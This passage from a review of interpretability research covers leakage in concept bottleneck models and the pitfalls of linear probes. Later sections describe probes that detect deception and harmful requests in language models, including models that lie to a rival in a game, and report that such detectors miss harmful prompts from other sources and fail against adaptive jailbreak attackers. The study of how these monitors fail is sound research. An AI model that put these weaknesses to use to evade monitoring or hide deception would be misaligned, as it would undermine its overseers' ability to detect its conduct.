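The proposal is that leakage can be benign if the extra information is complete and stays out of the way of corrections. To define this, Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation, Ĉᵢ, into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the concept's score, and the unlabelled units act as one residual shared by all the concepts. R stands for all the residuals together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold, at least approximately:

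- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual supplies all the information about the label that the photograph contains but the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. The correctable part adds as much to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the example with four species, "black wings" provides 1 bit of information about the species and leaves 1 bit missing. If a hybrid model detects black wings perfectly and has one extra unit, both conditions require 1 bit.

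| What the extra unit records | Missing information it supplies | Information that only the wing score supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether the breast is red | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The species | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the unit for a red breast meets both conditions. A unit that records the species would make every prediction correct, but it would also make the wing score redundant, so correcting that score might not change the predicted label.

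### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. For a hybrid model it is

L_int = average of L_y(f(c, r), y).

This is the task loss when the label predictor receives the true concepts, c, and the residual, r, that the encoder computed from the photograph. It trains the model to give the right label after a user has corrected every concept.

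A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value L_int can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the residual are both known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can't change it. To lower the loss, the encoder has to increase I(Y; R | C), the quantity sufficiency requires. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit if the extra unit records nothing and 0 if it records whether the breast is red.

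The lowest loss is also 0 if the unit records the species, so L_int alone doesn't guarantee localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization anyway, because networks tend to learn simpler solutions and copying a concept into the residual is unnecessary when the label predictor already has its true value. The paper's evidence is an ordinary network trained on CUB with L_int but no concept loss. During training, 22 of its units received true concept values as though those units were concept scores. The trained network responded well to corrections, and each unit had learned to predict its own concept, with an average AUC of 0.81.

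This shows that training with corrected concepts can teach a network to represent each concept in its intended place. It is weaker evidence that the residual holds no copies, because the ordinary task loss still applies to predicted concepts, which are sometimes wrong. When the encoder misjudges the wings, a second source of information about them helps.

L_int also can't preserve information that a correction erases. On AwA2 with nine concepts, plain joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but corrections lowered the joint models' accuracy. The approach works best for models that keep their extra information where corrections don't erase it, such as hybrid and concept embedding models.

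### A leaky model that resembles a non-leaky one

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test uses a version of CUB with 22 concepts from 7 of the dataset's 28 groups of related attributes. It compares an independent CBM, which should leak very little, with a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units, trained with L_int. Both have linear label predictors.

The hybrid model identified the right species in 73.31% of photographs and the independent model in 47.61%. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid model. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so its extra units must provide information that the 22 concepts lack.

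Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the inputs that matter most to each label predictor, listing the five with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and independent models' lists shared 4.31 inputs on average. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly different, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Five inputs chosen at random from the hybrid model's 522 would share about 0.05, so chance does not explain the overlap. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why researchers who call the independent model interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid model.

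The difference in accuracy is less direct evidence for the argument about incomplete concepts than it seems. In Marcou and colleagues' 22-concept version of CUB, made by the same procedure, the true concepts allowed higher accuracy than the leaky model achieved here, so the hybrid model's extra units probably make up for many errors in detecting concepts. AwA2 with nine concepts is a better example because the leaky models outperformed a linear predictor given the true concepts.

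### What the other 500 units contribute

The shared weights and the response to corrections are good evidence that the hybrid model uses its named concepts much as the independent model does. But they don't show how much the other 500 units contribute to a prediction.

Suppose that for one species the five largest weights are all 2, and the 500 extra units each have a weight of 0.1. The five weights add up to 10 and the 500 add up to 50. If the units have values of similar size and push in the same direction, they can outweigh the five named concepts, even though none of the extra units would appear in a list of the top five. Tong and colleagues analysed a photograph of frying in which small contributions did add up in this way.

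The accuracies suggest that the extra units contribute a lot. The hybrid model must be right and the independent model wrong on at least 25.7% of the test photographs. The two models detect the concepts about equally well and give the most weight to nearly the same ones, so the extra units probably decided most of these cases.

Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its side channel. For a linear model of celebrity photographs, they therefore added up the weights on all the concepts and on all the unnamed units separately. Their test of switching the channel off measures the dependence more directly. By their formula, 1,000 test images are enough to estimate the share of unchanged predictions to within about four percentage points with 95% confidence. (Their own example says two, which seems to be a mistake.)

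*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) is similarly careful about its results. It gives models wrong concepts as well as true ones, since a model that bypasses its concepts should lose little accuracy when they are wrong. But it describes the results as a measure of how responsive a model is to its concepts, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly describes what the model used, can be tested. A list of 22 concepts fails the test if switching off the other 500 units changes the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that many claims about interpretability can't be tested because the people who make them don't define "interpretability". That is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it doesn't apply to faithfulness.

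### Can a non-leaky model explain any more?

In Espinosa Zarlenga's view, when the concept set is incomplete, neither a leaky nor a non-leaky model can fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no good reason for a developer to choose the non-leaky model, since it is much less accurate.

This reply is mistaken because explaining the bird is different from explaining the model. If the only concept is "black wings", it can't explain why a photograph shows a scarlet tanager and not a crow. But it can fully explain a hard CBM's answer, because the label predictor receives nothing else. The hard CBM will often be wrong, and a user can see that nothing in the explanation separates the two species. A leaky model might identify the tanager correctly every time, but the user would see the same explanation, which omits the leaked information the model used.

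The distinction matters most to people who combine a model's output with other evidence. In the biopsy example, a clinician who knows that a recommendation depends only on the listed concepts can adjust it if a scan shows metastases. If the recommendation may already reflect signs of spread, she can't tell whether the adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

Someone sorting thousands of bird photographs doesn't have this problem and would probably prefer the more accurate model. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can be useful, but the user needs to know that it is partial and, ideally, how much is missing.

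### A true correction that makes the prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues showed that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, as is Christopher Banerji, who also co-wrote Parisini and colleagues' paper on the harms of leakage.

Their theorem relies on a constructed example, restated here with birds. Suppose birdwatchers get 1 point for a bird with black wings and 10 more if it has a red breast. Half of all birds have each feature, independently of the other, and a model has to predict the points. The model has one named concept, "black wings", which it gets wrong for 1% of birds, and one extra unit.

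The extra unit doesn't record the breast directly. It is 1 if the predicted wing value and the true breast value differ, and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor works out the breast by comparing the unit with the wing value. For a bird with black wings and a red breast, which is worth 11 points, this can happen:

| | Wing value | Extra unit | Inferred breast value | Predicted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
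| Wings detected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Wings missed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Wings missed, then corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the model misses the wings, it still infers the breast correctly and is only 1 point off. Correcting that mistake changes how the label predictor interprets the extra unit, so the prediction is then 10 points off. The average squared error over all birds rises from 0.01 to 1. Making a red breast worth more points would increase the harm without limit.

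Yet the model satisfies localization exactly, because the wing value adds 1 bit to what the extra unit provides, the same amount the true concept provides on its own. It nearly satisfies sufficiency, because the extra unit supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit that the concept lacks. This share approaches 1 as wing errors become rarer.

The example would work even without the small shortfall. If another unit recorded whether the wing prediction was wrong, both conditions would hold exactly. A label predictor that used both units would always be right before any correction, but it would make mistakes once someone corrected the wings. The two conditions describe what information the representation contains, but the effect of a correction also depends on how the label predictor responds to a combination of values it may never have received before.

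The example is artificial, and a linear label predictor couldn't make the comparison it requires, but linear models can have a simpler version of the same problem. If an encoder tends to score a crow's black wings too low, an extra unit can learn to add the missing amount. When a user corrects the wing score, the extra unit still adds that amount, so the label predictor counts it twice.

The theorem also assumes that the residual stays fixed during a correction, so it doesn't apply directly to Marcou and colleagues' model, which adjusts its residual when a concept changes. The example has only one concept, so correcting it means correcting every concept. Since that correction is what goes wrong, L_int would penalise the example heavily. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to the loss meant to encourage it.

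### Correcting only some of the concepts

The objection to the loss L_int is that it covers only the case where every concept has its true value. With 50 concepts, that is one of about 10¹⁵ possible sets of corrections. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of harm, both measured as a rise in average task loss compared with making no corrections. Endpoint harm is a rise after the user has corrected every concept, and partial harm is a rise after the user has corrected only some.

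Their remedy is to penalise any single correction that makes things worse. If S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one, the monotonic loss is

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S).

If correcting the wings raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.56, the penalty is 0.06. If it lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. Checking every correction would take too long, so the training procedure checks a few random ones for each batch of photographs. The penalty can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting its concepts.

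The first test of the two losses used artificial data with five named concepts, which allowed a check of every order of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful stage. L_int removed the average endpoint harm but left some partial harm, and adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

They then trained hybrid models on CUB, using the labels for individual photographs. They chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts, some much more informative about the species than others, and tested each model with the same 512 random orders of correction. Less complete concept sets led to more harm of both kinds. These are the averages for the models trained with L_int, with and without the new loss.

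| Training | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful stage | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_int only | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| L_int and L_mono | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by 92.6% and barely lowered accuracy. But the harm was small to begin with. A rise of 0.0054 in the prediction loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.800 to about 0.796. An order counts as harmful if it includes any rise above 0.00000001, so the 91.2% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. However, these are averages over all the test photographs, and the harm could still be serious for a few of them.

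The corrections also brought very little benefit. In the models trained with L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, so the named concepts can have had little overall influence on the predictions. L_mono would not penalise a model that ignored its concepts entirely, because its intervention harm would be zero. Anyone who uses this loss therefore needs to check that corrections help, not only that they do no harm.

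The concept predictions also got slightly worse. Their mean squared error was 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

### What each side counts as interpretable

Espinosa Zarlenga judges a model by its label accuracy, its concept accuracy and its response to corrections, and the hybrid model does well on all three.

Almudévar and colleagues want each score to contain only information about its concept. They write that the resulting loss of accuracy "should not be viewed negatively" because it shows that the model relies less on other information. Parisini and colleagues also argue that developers should reduce leakage to keep models interpretable.

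Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability, which helps to explain why the two sides disagree about the same model. A model has functional interpretability if people can understand how it gets from its inputs to the label, for example by reading the weights of a linear predictor. It has representation interpretability if those inputs have a known meaning. The hybrid model has functional interpretability. But 500 of its 522 inputs have no names, so it has representation interpretability only to the extent that its predictions don't depend on those 500.

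*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard than the three measurements. It requires that a user can correctly predict a model's outputs, and that the model's variables have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user. A user who sees only the 22 concept scores would often fail to predict the hybrid model's answer, and the 500 unnamed units have no agreed meaning. By this standard, the hybrid model is at best partly interpretable.

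Researchers agree more about how to build such models. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for information that the task needs and the concepts lack, so that the concept scores can stay pure. Espinosa Zarlenga also wants the extra information kept apart from whatever a correction changes, and counts Almudévar and colleagues' penalty on impure scores among the methods that encourage benign leakage. They still disagree about whether a prediction that depends on the separate variable counts as explained.

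## Probes that score well for the wrong reasons

A concept bottleneck model has a layer built to hold concept scores. Most neural networks don't, so researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a network represents a concept. They run labelled examples through the trained network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the network unchanged. If the classifier does well on new examples, they usually conclude that the layer represents the concept.

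In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on language models' activations to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right more than 90% of the time on larger reasoning models. The paper compares such a signal to a car's "check engine" light. High accuracy alone does not show that these models represent their own deception internally, or that the probe has found that representation.

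A probe can be accurate because it has memorised the right answers for particular inputs, or because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Even if it detects real information about the concept, the network may never use that information.

### Random labels as a test of memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. A probe with enough capacity could do well by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag, even if ELMo had no general representation of nouns and verbs.

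A control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only learn the task by identifying the words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

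| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, so you can't tell from this accuracy that two of them can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as they learn grammar. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one large hidden layer learned the random rule slightly better than the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably reduce this memorisation, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

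Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags and looked like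 the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that a network's activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels. This assumption is usually false because the activations contain information about which word is being labelled.

Control tasks are more informative when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of a model working through a problem to predict which states will recover the right answer when the researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes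 everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Cues that come with the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a cue that accompanies a concept even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

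Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on examples that a flat boundary can separate. Suppose a network represents birds with two activations, one for wing darkness and one for body size, and we train a probe for "black wings" on four birds.

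| Wings | Darkness | Size | Distance from boundary, darkness only | Distance from boundary, darkness plus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Black | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Pale | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Pale | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Darkness alone classifies every bird correctly, and size has no correlation with wing colour in this dataset. But size matches wing colour for the two birds nearest the boundary. Adding size to darkness increases their distance from the boundary from 1 to 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe gives the two activations equal weight. It still classifies all four birds correctly. But for a very small bird with black wings, with a darkness of 1 and a size of −3, the sum is −2 and the probe classifies the wings as pale.

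Real probes rely heavily on such cues. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on the activations of an image network. For each object, they then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with these images as its only positive examples. The second probes were never trained on a correctly labelled example of their object, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

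The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. This figure is less surprising than the accuracy, because the first probe had selected the second one's training images. The paper's visualisations suggest that both probes relied on the background. The ordinary probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. Training a probe to match the object's outline reduced this reliance on the background.

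### Harmful requests, deception and truth

Developers would like to use probes to detect dangerous requests to language models, where relying on a wrong cue has practical consequences. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, then tested them on other collections. The table shows the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the columns name the source of the harmful ones.

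| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 41.7% | 15.2% |

A detector with near-perfect accuracy in the usual test therefore missed most harmful requests from other sources. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were also over 95% accurate on most of the original combinations, so a detector can do well in the usual test without any grasp of harm.

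To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure as well, it flagged only 4%. When they asked the language model itself whether prompts were harmful, it was right about more than 99% of the original AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. The probe had relied on sentence structure, an easier signal than the harmfulness that the model could evidently detect.

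Wang and colleagues trained each probe on just two collections, so it could rely on any difference between them, including the style of the questions. Broader training data might have made those cues much less useful, so the evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that superficial pattern-matching is inherent in probing.

Deception probes have a similar problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed each instruction with the same statement of fact, and trained a probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They then tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own answers.

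The average AUC was 0.689. The probes scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it knew. Probes trained separately on each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although quirks of the individual datasets may explain some of that performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

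*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels of a probe for the truth can make it get its answers backwards when a model lies, giving an AUC below 0.5. Such a score is especially easy to misread as evidence that the model has learned to hide what it knows. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

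| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies can't tell whether it has learned the secret bit or the answer the game calls for, because the two are always equal with allies and opposite only with rivals. On a model that lied to rivals every time, a probe trained with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have found only a copy of the bit from the prompt.

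Validating the probes on more conversations with allies wouldn't expose the ambiguity. In another model, two probes were both 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Jayabahu claims only that a low score can't establish by itself that a model has stopped representing the truth, not that the ambiguity explains the low scores in other studies.

Better training data won't fix every failure, because sometimes the activations change. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them. They trained new probes on the altered text so that the probes could adapt. On one set of simple statements, the AUC began at 0.96 or higher but fell steadily as the text became less predictable to the model. It fell in the same way on three harder datasets.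 Testing only one wording can therefore overstate how well a model separates truth from falsehood.

### Information the network has but doesn't use

Even if a probe avoids all these mistakes and detects exactly the concept its trainer intended, the network may not use that concept.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this data, so it couldn't help the network choose an answer. A probe of this network still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe of a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

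Much of the information about tense came from the networks' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the embeddings started out random, the probe's accuracy fell to around 63%. This was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In a simpler experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random later in the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Larger networks kept more of this information.

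To test whether a network uses a property, one can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, first train a linear probe for the property. If w is the direction the probe uses, scaled to length one, and h is the list of activations, they replace h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

Now w · h′ is always zero, so the probe gives every example the same score. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they pass the altered activations to the rest of the network. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

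They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
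| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions, while removing part-of-speech information hurt them a great deal. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT relied on the property, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

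The result for phrase boundaries also applies to only one stage of the network. In this test, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid those words, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that positive results from amnesic probing can be misleading. In the example with four birds, the probe for black wings uses darkness and size equally. Removing its direction moves both the bird with darkness 1 and size 1 and the bird with darkness −1 and size −1 to (0, 0). A classifier that used only size can then no longer tell these two birds apart. Its accuracy falls when we remove "black wings", so we would wrongly conclude from amnesic probing that it had been using wing colour.

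Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with text classifiers trained not to use a particular concept. On one dataset, repeatedly removing the concept eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network used the concept. The finding that removing phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy is more reliable, although the method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and a later layer might use what remains.

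Boxo and colleagues applied the same repeated removal to deception and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model, from which a probe could detect it. A probe's success on one of them is therefore weak evidence of which direction the model uses, if it uses any.

### When the best predictor has the least effect

Another way to test a probe is to change the activations along its direction and check whether the network's output changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with probes for a person's birth year in the language model Llama-2-7B. For example, they took the name of someone born in the 1920s, replaced its activation along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and asked the model to complete the birth year. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

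| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error in the model's answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to change the answer | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The order of the three is reversed between the two columns. Changing the activations along the ordinary probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as when the researchers changed nothing.

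The reason lies in how linear regression sets its weights. Take the directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense that they have no correlation. For each direction, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance with the birth year of 5, while another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.05 and 10, so the nearly constant direction gets 200 times as much weight. With λ/n = 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.001, and the first direction dominates.

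A nearly constant direction can have a small covariance with the target by chance when the sample is limited. Emneby and colleagues measured prediction error on the same data they used to fit the probes, so some of the ordinary probe's advantage on Llama may be overfitting. But they found the same pattern in a toy network for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length, which rules out sampling error. The network's activations did contain the information along those directions, but changing them had almost no effect. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions rather than by prediction error.

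Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then listed the features most aligned with the probe and those most important to the model's answers. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed 6%.

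### A concept layer is a set of probes

The concept layer of a post-hoc CBM is a set of probes like these, and the label predictor learns from their scores. Mistakes that would only lower a probe's accuracy in an ordinary probing study can therefore give the label predictor useful information if they follow a pattern.

Suppose a post-hoc CBM classifies photographs as indoors or outdoors, using "horse" as one of its concepts. The test set has ten photographs of cows in fields and ten of cows in barns. None shows a horse, so the true concept can't help predict the label. But the horse probe responds to grass, and it wrongly detects a horse in eight of the fields and one of the barns. A label predictor that answers "outdoors" whenever the probe detects a horse will be right for 17 of the 20 photographs, or 85%. The model will explain each "outdoors" answer by the presence of a horse, which is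 false every time. As with the 9s that an encoder mistakes for 4s, rounding the scores wouldn't remove the information about the setting.

A concept layer can also rely on memorisation, learning CUB's majority-voted attributes by recognising the species, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes could learn tags by recognising words. A developer could test for this by giving each species random attributes and training a second concept layer on those. If the second layer does nearly as well as the first on new photographs, high concept accuracy is not evidence that the model detects wings or beaks.

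The label predictor in a post-hoc CBM can also use information that the original network ignored, just as a new classifier could use the phrase boundaries that BERT didn't use. The CBM's explanation therefore describes the new model at best. It may be a poor guide to how the original network, with its original final layer, reached the same answer.

### Probes as detectors

Much of this matters less when a probe is used only for detection. If a model's activations reliably indicate that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, a probe can flag the request whether or not the model uses that information. This is the best argument for judging probes by how well they predict, and companies already rely on it.

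*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of probes to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes very little extra compute. The best probes did about as well as a separate language model that classified the same requests, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A combined system, which used the language model only when the probe's result was inconclusive, made fewer errors than the language model alone with about a fiftieth of its compute.

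A detector still has to work on the data it will be used on, so relying on a cue that merely accompanies the target is as much a problem here as elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' probes would have been useless as alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on nine kinds of data, each different in some way from the training data. Some were attacks, in single prompts, long documents or conversations. Others were harmless, including requests chosen because they resembled attacks. Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), automatically generated attacks and all the long documents appeared only in the final test.

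Long documents caused particular trouble because many probes average their scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and a 50-token attack inside a 50,000-token document is only a thousandth of the tokens being averaged. Probes that used the highest score rather than the average handled long documents better, but Kramár and colleagues found that performing well across all the tests also required varied training data.

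Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score gives another useful check. It uses only the examples where the suspected cue and the property disagree, such as harmless questions containing the word "kill", and compares the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on data in which the cue doesn't vary:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the comparison probe)|.

If the probe gets 45% of these examples right and the comparison probe gets 90% right, the score is 0.5. A score near zero suggests that the probe doesn't depend on that cue, but the developer has to suspect the cue before testing for it.

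The rate of false alarms needs its own test because real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 110 false alarms for every real one. It would be 99% accurate, slightly less than a detector that never raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set the threshold for their probes.

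Developers also have to repeat these tests whenever they retrain the model. A probe may depend on information that the model doesn't need, and further training won't necessarily keep that information in the same place. Jayabahu cites a study in which further training left probes with an average AUC of 0.376 outside their original domain, even though the training didn't target the probes.

People who want to evade a probe will also look for inputs it misses. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts, so a test on a fixed set of known attacks will overstate how well a probe protects a deployed model.

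## Predictive performance as a check on other interpretability methods

An explanation has to be true as well as predict accurately, so a high score on a predictive test supports an explanation only if a false one would be unlikely to score as well.

Suppose that before a test, a method's explanations are as likely to be faithful as not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are faithful once they have passed is

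P(faithful | pass) = P(pass | faithful) / (P(pass | faithful) + P(pass | unfaithful)).

Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful before it is tested. If faithful explanations pass the test 95% of the time and unfaithful ones pass 90% of the time, passing raises that probability only to 0.95 / 1.85, or 51%. If unfaithful ones pass only 10% of the time, passing raises it to 90%.

| Faithful explanations that pass | Unfaithful explanations that pass | Probability of being faithful after a pass | After a fail |
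|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |

In the last row, passing the performance check is evidence against the explanation. This can happen when a CBM's concept set is incomplete, because a model that uses only its named concepts can't be as accurate as a leaky one.

The rates in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But researchers can get a rough idea of the second column by building explanations that should fail and measuring how well they score. They have done this for CBMs using random concepts, and similar tests now exist for three other interpretability methods.

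### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions without labels. It approximates the activations x as a sum,

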